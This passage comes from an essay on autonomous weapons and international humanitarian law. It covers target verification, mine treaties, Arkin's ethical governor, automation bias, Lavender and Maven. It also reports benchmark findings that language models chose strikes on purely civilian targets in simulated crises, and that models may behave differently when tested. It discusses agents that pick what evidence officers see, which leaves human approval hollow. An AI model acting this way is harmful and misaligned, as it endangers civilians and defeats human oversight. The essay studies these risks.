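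Asaro could welcome this conclusion and demand that a human finish the verification. But someone could equally conclude that the machine may finish it, and Sari himself examines how people and machines can share the four parts. The better answer seems to depend on the target profile. If only enemy missiles could match the profile in a given stretch of sea, finding the particular missile raises no further legal question, and a machine can do it. If the profile describes a common lorry, a match doesn't show whether this lorry is carrying soldiers or a family, and neither does a judgement the commander made an hour ago about lorries in general.

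### Every possible strike

Because the user doesn't know which strikes will occur, the ICRC says he must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, no matter who or what triggers them. He must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, including changes in people's status and in the military advantage. The ICRC therefore calls for strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

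The effect of a time limit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose civilian vehicles matching the target profile enter the search area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). Four times as many such vehicles might enter an area four times as large, which would change the exponent to −4*t*/10.

| Search time | Original area | Area four times as large |
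|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2% | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 26% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 70% | 99% |

So the same munition, with the same software, has about a 5% chance of meeting such a vehicle in half an hour and a 70% chance in twelve hours. Searching the larger area for three hours is as risky as searching the original one for twelve. A commander who gets permission for a longer search should therefore expect to need a smaller area, unless he can find a better target profile.

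Short searches don't reduce the risk much if the commander repeats them without checking the road in between. Twenty-four half-hour searches add up to twelve hours, so the chance of at least one civilian vehicle is again 70%. Checking the road before each search helps. If a drone can spot vehicles ten minutes before they reach the area, the commander can wait until none is coming and then release a munition for ten minutes with very little risk. The same check covers only the first third of a half-hour search, and hardly any of a twelve-hour one.

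Real traffic is also less random than the formula assumes. If people flee a village after the first explosion, twenty vehicles may arrive within minutes of each other on a road that had been empty all week. A commander who relied on the average would be most wrong when the most people were on the road, so he would have to consider how people will react to his own attack.

The calculation also shows an ambiguity in the ICRC's standard. The ICRC says that activating a weapon is an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. A 70% chance surely meets that description, but it is less clear that a 5% chance does. The words "any and all possible strikes" would seem to rule out the search even at 5%, because a strike on a civilian vehicle is unlikely but possible. Yet Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets,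 not to rule out every mistake. Elsewhere in its paper, the ICRC asks only that users predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty".

The standard makes more sense if "possible" means something like "realistically possible". Even so, 5% is not a small risk, since about five in a hundred such searches would encounter a civilian vehicle. If the commander could nearly eliminate the risk by checking the road and searching for ten minutes, the duty to take feasible precautions already requires him to, and no stricter standard is necessary.

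An attacker also can't make a large area easier to judge by treating it as one target. Article 51 forbids attackers to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single objective. Boulanin and colleagues think it is still unclear how this applies to a weapon with several targets in different places. The weapon might need new human guidance for each target, or it might not if the targets all belong to one larger military objective.

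### What states did about mines

Since at least 1907, states have regulated weapons that nobody fires at a chosen target. That year's Hague Convention on automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, and anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. The Convention also forbade laying mines off an enemy's coast with the sole aim of intercepting merchant ships, and it required precautions to protect peaceful shipping. None of these rules required anyone to decide on each explosion.

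States at first took the same approach on land. A 1980 protocol restricted landmines and booby traps, and a 1996 amendment added rules on fencing and monitoring minefields and on how long some mines may stay active. According to the ICRC, most states soon decided that these limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it.

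The mine ban offers Asaro some support. It covers mines that explode because a person comes near or touches them, but not mines that a soldier sets off by command. The explosive can be identical in both, so the legal difference is whether a human decides to set it off.

However, the history of mines is evidence against Asaro's view that IHL already required a human decision. If Additional Protocol I had implicitly required one for each use of lethal force in 1977, every victim-activated mine would have become unlawful, and it would have made little sense for states to negotiate fences and time limits for mines in 1980 and 1996. States needed a new treaty to ban anti-personnel mines, and they still allow anti-vehicle mines. The 1980 and 1996 agreements came after the Protocol, and neither treats the lack of a human decision as a violation in itself. This weakens a reply Asaro could make, that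 mines are an old exception states tolerated out of habit.

The history also shows the danger of relying on advance judgement. An officer might reasonably have laid a minefield where only enemy soldiers walked. Then the front moved, somebody lost the map, and farmers came back to their fields. The mines stayed active for decades, far beyond any period that he could have judged. A loitering munition has a shorter life because it runs out of fuel. The Israeli Harpy NG, which hunts for radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a source that Jensen quotes. In the example above, a nine-hour flight would still mean a 59% chance of meeting a civilian vehicle that matched the profile. When a user can't supervise a weapon and switch it off, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself.

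### Shells, missiles and "each and every case"

It makes more sense to read Asaro as requiring a human decision on each target than on each death. A gunner who shells an enemy battery has chosen the battery as his target, but he doesn't know who is standing beside the guns and may kill a cook who has just arrived. Asaro can't mean that a human must decide on each death, because that rule would forbid most of the weapons armies have used since the invention of gunpowder.

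On that reading, a cruise missile is acceptable even on a long flight. Suppose an officer fires one at a bridge 1,600 kilometres away. At 800 kilometres an hour it takes two hours to arrive, and by then a bus may be crossing. The officer satisfies Asaro's rule because he made a specific, conscious and deliberate decision about the bridge, even though his information is two hours old when the missile arrives. Another officer watches a stretch of desert for a day, sees only enemy tanks, and releases a munition to search the area for ten minutes. She violates the rule because she hasn't picked out a particular tank. Yet her judgement is more recent than his, and civilians are probably safer from her munition. If the purpose of requiring a human decision is to make sure that someone has considered the people who might die, it is odd to allow the missile and forbid the munition.

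Sensor-fused artillery shells make the difficulty worse. Each shell releases a few submunitions that scan the ground below and fire at any vehicle they detect. A gunner who has seen ten tanks in a field can fire such a shell at them, but he doesn't choose which tank it hits. Asaro's rule, read strictly, would forbid this but allow him to cover the same field with ordinary shells, which would probably do more damage to a neighboring farm.

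In a similar case, states have treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to permit it. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, a treaty meant to protect civilians, bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets but exempts some with fewer than ten submunitions. The exemption requires, among other things, that each submunition be able to detect and engage a single target object and have electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself.

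Asaro could say that the gunner's "case" is the group of ten tanks, so one decision about the group is enough. This is reasonable and close to the American rule that lets an operator select a specific group of targets. But the officer in the desert could then say that her case is whatever tanks are in this valley during the next ten minutes. Both sides would now accept that one human judgement may cover several possible strikes, and would disagree only about how large a group, how large an area and how long a period it can cover, which the ICRC's limits are meant to address.

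The best defence of a strict rule is that it is harder to stretch. If officers may make the judgement ten minutes before a strike, somebody will ask for an hour, then a night, and each extension will look small compared with the last. An investigator may also find it easier to check whether a person selected a target than whether an officer adequately considered what might drive through a valley. These are good reasons for states to consider adopting Asaro's rule in a treaty, perhaps with exceptions for sensor-fused shells and missile defences. They give less support for reading the rule into Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible and sets no fixed interval between the judgement and the strike.

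## Whether machines could comply better than soldiers

A rule that a human must decide on each target is harder to defend if machines would kill fewer of the wrong people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that they eventually would. He expects robots to behave better in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly, and he thinks soldiers have set a low standard.

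### How soldiers behave

Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, it was the first survey in the series to ask about battlefield ethics. About 10% of respondents admitted mistreating noncombatants, which meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of respondents thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Very angry respondents were about twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

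These figures are troubling, but they don't measure how often soldiers attack the wrong people. A soldier who has never mistreated a civilian may still mistake a farmer for a fighter. The survey also didn't count engagements, so it can't be used to calculate how many wrongful deaths a machine would have to stay below. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans that doesn't separate witnesses from killers. It found that all those who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants.

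Arkin gives six reasons why robots might do better:

- They don't need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when they are unsure of a target.
- They may eventually have better sensors than people, such as radar that sees through walls.
- Designers can leave out fear and anger.
- They needn't share the human habit of fitting new information to what one already believes.
- They can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
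- They can watch the soldiers they work with and report violations.

Better sensors and faster analysis can also help a person who makes the decision, and an unarmed robot can report war crimes. On self-preservation, Asaro replies that remotely operated weapons already take soldiers out of danger, which removes many of the pressures that cause mistakes. Arkin's partial answer is that distance causes its own problems, since a pilot in Nevada who bombs people in Afghanistan may lose the sense that he is killing anyone.

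The best reasons for letting the machine decide are therefore that it doesn't get angry and doesn't cling to a mistaken reading of events. Arkin's example of such a misreading is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that members of the crew reported the airliner was descending towards them, even though the ship's own equipment had correctly recorded it climbing.

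Arkin also lists motives for killing civilians, such as revenge, profit and ethnic cleansing, and notes that AI lacks them. But commanders often adopt these aims as policy, and a robot might carry out an order to kill civilians more reliably than a conscript, who could refuse.

He also cites a US Army study of 400 men from the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have questioned this figure, but if it is even roughly right, soldiers' reluctance to fire spares many enemy soldiers whom they could lawfully kill. A comparison that counts only violations would miss this restraint, which Shany and Shereshevsky fear losing.

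### The ethical governor

To keep a robot within the law, Arkin's laboratory designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It is a program that sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor does the following:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
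2. It retrieves the constraints that apply. Prohibitions from the law of war are in a long-term store, which nobody can change without special permission from two people. The rules for the particular mission are in a short-term store.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would violate any of them, the governor blocks it.
4. It checks whether the mission's rules require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
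5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the governor blocks the attack.
6. It lets the robot fire if the attack has passed every check. If not, it reports which constraint was the obstacle, so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan.

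The laboratory tested this on a simulated drone. In one test, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it under a rule against attacking targets near cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, though the people in the taxi might die. It allowed that risk because the designers had rated the convoy's importance 2 out of 5, and their table permitted a low level of civilian harm for such targets.

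The governor can address the worry that machines would always use all the force the law permits. It holds fire unless a mission rule calls for the attack, which is stricter than IHL. The rule about landmarks is also stricter, since IHL doesn't generally protect soldiers just because they are in a cemetery.

But the simulation gave the governor correct descriptions of the scene. Its designers assumed that recognition software would one day identify targets accurately and report how certain it was. If the software labels a wedding party as a group of soldiers, the governor may detect no violation. Like the formal models of proportionality, the governor also needs someone to decide what counts as a landmark and how much harm is acceptable in attacking a convoy. And an operator could switch off individual constraints, so the design offers less protection against an army that intends to break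 the law.

Arkin wrote that "daunting problems" remained, including recognizing targets, translating treaties into usable code and assigning responsibility. He said it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

### Doing as well as soldiers

Arkin wants robots that outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances". A slightly weaker standard would let an army use a machine if it does at least as well as soldiers would in similar conditions. This standard fits Schmitt and Thurnher's view that the law shouldn't demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. It is sensible for anyone who mainly wants fewer wrongful deaths, but hard to apply.

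Asaro pointed out in 2012 that no measure existed for comparing machines with soldiers, and that people might not be able to agree on one. Suppose that in the same hundred engagements a machine kills two civilians and six soldiers who were surrendering, while a human unit kills four civilians and nobody who was surrendering. The machine kills fewer civilians, but the human unit causes fewer wrongful deaths overall. A machine that never fires causes no wrongful deaths, so the measure must also include how many lawful targets the machine and the soldiers hit. Someone must also choose which soldiers to compare the machine with, since a rested crew that can radio a lawyer will do better than exhausted conscripts.

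"Like conditions" matters just as much. An army will probably use its machines first in easy places, which can make them look better than they are:

| | Wrongful strikes by soldiers | Wrongful strikes by machines |
|---|---|---|
| In towns | 45 of 900 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| In the desert | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Overall | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

In these invented figures, the machines do twice as badly as the soldiers in both the desert and the towns. Their overall record is still much better than the soldiers' because they did most of their fighting in the desert. A general who saw only the totals in the bottom row might send the machines into the towns, where the soldiers do better.

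Rare errors are difficult to measure even when the conditions match. If soldiers strike wrongly once in 1,000 engagements, a machine would have to complete about 3,000 without error before a tester could be 95% confident that its error rate is lower. If it makes one error, the number rises to about 4,700. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the tester recognises every error. But a software flaw can cause the same mistake in every copy at once, and in war, investigators often can't establish whether a person who was killed was a fighter.

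The enemy will also try to make the weapon fail. Asaro quotes Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon policymaker, who listed enemy adaptation and degraded communications among the reasons autonomous systems end up in situations their designers didn't foresee. If fighters discover that a weapon spares anyone carrying a stretcher, they can carry stretchers to protect themselves. They might also trick it into attacking civilians to discredit its owner. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but a soldier who has seen one can warn others by radio, whereas a weapon may need new software. A machine's error rate in last year's tests is therefore a less reliable guide to how it will perform against an enemy who has since studied it.

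### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models follow IHL when they give military advice. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports the most encouraging results, from an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests designed to elicit violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused over 98%. The requests were openly unlawful, though, and a commander is more likely to ask for help with a legitimate aim that could be achieved illegally.

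*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each play all six countries in 30 simulated crises. In each of 14 turns, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to strikes on airbases, power stations and refugee camps. Gemini attacked at least one purely civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama in 66.7%.

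GPT-4o did very well at refusing openly unlawful requests and much worse at choosing lawful actions during a long crisis. The two tests differ in too many ways for us to identify the cause of this gap, but the results show that a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee lawful choices. Drinkall also found that the average civilian harm assigned to the models' strikes rose from 16.5 deaths in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. He based these figures on a few past attacks, so he treats them as relative indicators. Even so, the increase casts some doubt on the idea that software will stay calm because it has no anger. His list of actions was also artificial, because it included ready-made strikes on hospitals and gave the models no way to redesign an attack.

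The test closest to a commander's legal problem is *WARBENCH*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, turned fighting since 1945 into 136 written scenarios with the names removed. Nine models had to recommend a course of action in situations that involved human shields, cultural sites or military targets near protected buildings. Military lawyers wrote checklists for judging the answers, and three language models applied them by majority vote. The compliance score is the share of occasions on which a legal constraint applied and the model's recommendation respected it:

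| Models | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85.0% to 92.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and attacks on civilians 19%. The models mostly broke rules they had failed to identify. The small models sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Li and colleagues also compressed the small models, as an army might to fit them into a cheap device, and one model's score fell from 31% to 7.5%. Every model gave worse tactical advice for towns than for open country, which is a bad sign because most civilians are in towns.

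Some refusals depended on the location of the conflict rather than on whether the attack was lawful. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused one from the former Soviet region.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The three models that acted as judges were also among the nine being tested. The paper says the tests took place in January and February 2026, but OpenAI released one of the models, GPT-5.4 Pro, in March. A score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of real strikes would be unlawful, because the scenarios concentrate on legal dilemmas. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested than in real use, a problem that *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises for judgements about war.

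All three tests gave the models written descriptions. A model that reads "a column of refugees is approaching from the north" has been given a fact that a weapon's camera might miss. Li and colleagues did delete or falsify parts of their scenarios, and report that performance fell badly as they removed information. None of the tests gave soldiers the same tasks or measured wrongful deaths in real fighting, so they can't establish whether Arkin is right.

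### Which of Asaro's technical claims still hold

The tests confirm that Asaro's description of AI as almost entirely fixed instructions, with little ability to learn, is out of date. Nobody gave the models in *WARBENCH* a rule for each scenario, yet the best of them usually found the relevant legal constraint. His claim that no known system could weigh incompatible legal perspectives is also much weaker now, though a checklist doesn't measure how well a model weighed them.

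Later evidence better supports his doubts about reliability. Even the best model in *WARBENCH* violated a legal constraint in 8% of the cases where one applied, and the small models did so in more than 60%.

An ethical governor would also be harder to verify if it learned from data. An engineer can read a fixed list of prohibitions and prove that the governor will never permit an attack that its inputs describe as near a hospital. Nobody can read a language model's training in that way. An army could keep the readable prohibitions by having a governor with fixed rules check attacks proposed by a learned model, but someone would still have to make sure that the descriptions reaching the governor were true.

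### A thousand engagements

Even perfect evidence wouldn't settle the moral disagreement. In a hypothetical 1,000 engagements, soldiers deciding alone would cause 50 wrongful deaths, soldiers advised by a machine would cause 35, and a machine deciding alone would cause 20.

Asaro would reject the machine acting alone, however well it performed. He answers arguments from accuracy by saying that a superior machine could "just as easily be used as an advisory system", and he would also put research money into improving human decisions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the only alternative to an accurate machine is an unaided soldier. Here, using the machine as an advisory system saves 15 lives, but another 15 people die who would have lived if the machine had decided alone.

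It matters why the soldiers do worse than the machine advising them. Perhaps they notice ten of its 20 mistakes and hold fire, but on 25 other occasions they shoot somebody against the machine's correct advice. The ten mistakes they miss and the 25 they add result in 35 deaths. The crew of the *Vincennes* made the second kind of mistake when they fired despite what their instruments showed.

If so, there is a better arrangement, in which a weapon fires only when the soldier and the machine both approve:

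| Who can fire | Wrongful deaths in 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|
| Soldiers alone | 50 |
| Soldiers with a machine's advice | 35 |
| The machine alone | 20 |
| Soldier and machine only together | 10 |

The soldiers still catch ten of the machine's mistakes, and the machine now prevents all 25 of the soldiers' mistakes. This also satisfies Asaro's rule, because he objects to machines that initiate lethal force and this one can only stop a shot. An ethical governor could also block shots from a weapon that a person fires.

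The arrangement also means that more lawful targets are missed. If the human and the machine each wrongly hold fire on 10% of them, independently of each other, together they miss 19%. An army may dislike that, but IHL doesn't require it to attack every lawful target. The arrangement also works only if the human examines each case. If he approves whatever the machine suggests, a tendency called automation bias, wrongful deaths go back up to 20.

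So the choice between human judgement and fewer deaths is often avoidable. When it isn't, Asaro's moral claim is hard to accept. The 15 extra people who die are the people IHL exists to protect, and most of them would presumably rather live than have a human consider their case and get it wrong. Asaro could reply that killing without a human decision wrongs everyone the machine kills, including the lawful targets, and he may be right, but that wrong would have to be very serious to outweigh 15 innocent lives.

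There are two better reasons not to judge the machines by the figure of 20 alone. Machines may make attacks cheaper and so more frequent. At 20 wrongful deaths per 1,000 engagements, an army that fights 2,500 engagements instead of 1,000 causes 50 wrongful deaths, as many as the soldiers caused in 1,000. The deaths might also fall mainly on one group, such as farmers whose tools look like rifles, who may not benefit from the lower total. An army could address both problems with limits on use and better testing.

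### When the machine can't ask

An advisory system can't work without a link to the person it advises. If the enemy jams the radio link to a munition, its owner must either have it hold fire or let it continue alone. Holding fire usually means losing military advantage rather than civilian lives, so Asaro can accept it more easily than a general can. Some technical remedies avoid radio jamming. For example, Russian and Ukrainian forces fly drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, although the fibre limits their range and can break.

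A strict rule requiring a human decision does much more harm when holding fire endangers civilians. Suppose that gunmen are attacking a village and an armed drone overhead could stop them, but it has lost contact with its operator. Under the rule, the drone must not fire, even if it recognises the gunmen more reliably than its operator would.

Speed creates a similar problem. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per target and 40 targets appear in a minute, an army needs 20 reviewers for that minute or must let some targets go. The army loses an opportunity if the targets are enemy trucks, but people may die while the reviewers work if they are missiles heading for a city, though Asaro would let negotiators exempt missile defences. The small language models in *WARBENCH* are not yet fast enough to solve this problem. They took roughly 17 to 31 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, and even the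 compressed ones met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios.

Newer AI may also make it harder to separate advising from deciding. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on language models take over initiative and interpretation, for example by combining intelligence from many sources, and so make human judgement ineffectual in that part of the process. An officer who receives only the agent's summary can't easily review what it left out. This weakens Asaro's claim that a good machine could just as easily advise, at least if the machine also selects what the officer sees.

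### Whether the law could require the machine

Article 57 requires commanders to choose means that keep civilian harm down, so it might even oblige them to use a machine if it caused fewer wrongful deaths. Asaro quotes a 2011 speech in which Jakob Kellenberger, a former president of the ICRC, said that remote-controlled weapons or robots might in some cases harm fewer civilians, and that the rule might then require a commander to consider whether they would give the same military advantage.

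Asaro accepts part of this reasoning. He agrees that an attacker who can choose between a precision-guided bomb and carpet bombing should use the precise one, other things being equal. He must therefore argue that other things are not equal when the more precise weapon is autonomous. But the duty to minimise civilian harm is in the text of Article 57, while the duty he defends, not to delegate the decision to kill, is at best implicit. A commander would find it hard to justify choosing the more harmful option because of an implicit rule.

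But the obligation would be narrow. Lawyers generally don't read Article 57 as requiring states to buy the best available weapons, so it would apply mainly to commanders who already had the machine. The commander would also need good reason to expect less harm in this particular attack, and the machine's average results in the desert wouldn't tell him much about an attack in a town. If the machine did even better with a human who could veto its strikes, and there was time for that review, Article 57 would favour keeping the human.

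The two duties can therefore call for different methods of attack only when a machine acting alone is the least harmful feasible way to attack. Even then, a commander could comply with both by calling off the attack, because Article 57 governs how he attacks and doesn't oblige him to attack, unless some other duty, such as protecting the villagers, required him to act.

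## Whether human approval amounts to human judgement

A soldier who has to approve every shot will catch a machine's mistakes only if he looks for them and can recognise them. Asaro accepts this, and says that a human in the process is necessary but not sufficient, because the person also needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. He writes that a poorly trained person who has to verify one target after another from a list on a screen, and press a button to authorise each attack, may be "no better than an automaton".

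People usually get less blame for decisions they made in a rush or without the facts. An army that builds a system that makes people decide this way therefore weakens the responsibility that was supposed to justify having a human there, and Asaro calls designing such a system irresponsible in itself. He also rejects the argument that machines may as well decide if people decide this badly, because the army put those people in a position to fail.

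An army can require a person to press a button to approve each use of lethal force, but it is much harder to ensure that the person considers the decision first.

### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. The crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data, but in 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

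*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Lauren Kahn is not the philosopher Kahn who criticised Asaro.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background in AI and 16% for those who knew most. Some of these changes corrected a wrong answer, so the figures measure how much AI advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

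Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 of the original participants, all of whom were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by looking carefully at the wings and tail, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, which is sensible. Their training may explain these results, although the two surveys were three years apart.

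Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include many rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and had nothing to change. AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each would have received it about 524 times (236 × 5 × 4/9). The reported percentages are based on 516 trials, which is nearly all of these.

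People deferred much more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% in the second (423 people), and accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second.

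Participants deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could make mistakes and they had committed to an answer before hearing its opinion. They could look at the image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so looking longer didn't help. The cadets could check the aircraft's wings, which probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. Time to deliberate does little to help someone who has nothing to check. Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task did not resemble real military procedures, and their participants were not specialists in identifying targets.

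Specialists may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias came largely from online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, and that it was much weaker when experts did their usual work. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an exception. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. This pattern is a concern for armies, because operators will come to trust a targeting system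 that has been right for weeks in the same way.

Advice can also change value judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one. The cadets then chose, on a five-step scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

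Robots and humans had almost the same influence, so the cadets were not especially susceptible to advice from machines. Some might have changed their answers without any advice, since no group was asked again without receiving it. Still, if an officer's view of how many civilian deaths are excessive depends on the latest recommendation, his approval adds little judgement of his own. An army could also give every officer the same software adviser, which it can't do with a human one.

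### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, software that the Israeli army had used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Lavender is a decision-support system, so a person formally authorises each strike. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or finding out why the software had picked someone. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was male. The software reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that it identified 37,000 potential targets. According to The Conversation, another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family.

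Checking that the target is male would catch very few mistakes. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them are not militants, and 95 of those 100 are men. A human who checks every name this way would remove five people and leave 95 errors among the remaining 995, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to 9.5%.

The army disputes this picture and says that the data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later *Washington Post* article and say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

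Despite the wide coverage, the evidence for the original account comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who had first-hand involvement according to Common Dreams. The 20-second figure comes from one of them. +972 shared their accounts with the *Guardian*, as Fortune (2024) notes, so the *Guardian*'s report is not independent confirmation. The officers' accounts may be accurate for their own units without showing that the whole army worked this way.

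If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made an important part of the judgement before a person approved each strike, when they set the software's confidence threshold. If the six officers are right, the approvals added almost nothing. Either way, the strikes would satisfy a rule that required only a human decision in each case.

The duty to verify targets requires more. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about a month's full-time work for 110 people. Some targets might escape in the meantime, and the army would have to keep its information up to date. But the army would struggle to claim that only 20 seconds of checking was feasible for a man it expects to find at home next week.

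### Faster targeting in Iran

The United States has used similar software, the Maven Smart System, in its war against Iran. The system combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Citing a Bloomberg report of March 2026, Kahn and colleagues say that the American command for the region used it extensively to bring information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, and that such systems helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

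Before that war, 20 people in an American army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person now handled over a hundred times as many. But much of the earlier staff's work may have been finding and copying data, so the thought given to each target didn't necessarily fall by the same proportion. Determining whether judgement suffered would require knowing which tasks the software had taken over and how long the remaining people spent looking at each target.

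*The New York Times* reported in March 2026 that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault in a strike on a school in Iran. Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon what role AI had played, but their question is not evidence that software caused the mistake.

### Software that chooses the evidence

An officer can judge only what he sees, even when he has plenty of time. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Jovana Davidovic argues that agents built on large language models will displace human judgement before anyone asks the officer to approve a strike. An agent here is a program that breaks a goal into steps, uses other software or equipment to carry them out, checks the results and tries again.

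Suppose a commander tells the agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent might detect a patch of blue on three cameras that matches the hostage's clothes, send a drone for a better view, decide that one sensor is unreliable in this light, and report the most likely truck. It may also raise or lower its estimate of a danger because of something it stored from an earlier mission. At each step the agent interprets the commander's words and decides what evidence to seek and when it has enough, so the result the commander sees depends on many choices that no person made.

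Davidovic thinks that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why a strike happened, and that signing off on an agent's selection of the evidence doesn't meet this standard, even though a person still takes the final decision. Davidovic gives the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She made the formal decision, but the mistake happened mainly because the officer withheld the video.

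She also considers judgement at other stages. Developers and testers exercise it, but she thinks their intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike once the agent has set its own sub-goals. Supervisors could watch the agent, but it processes so much that they would need another agent to monitor it, and they would then be judging whether the software was working properly rather than whether to attack.

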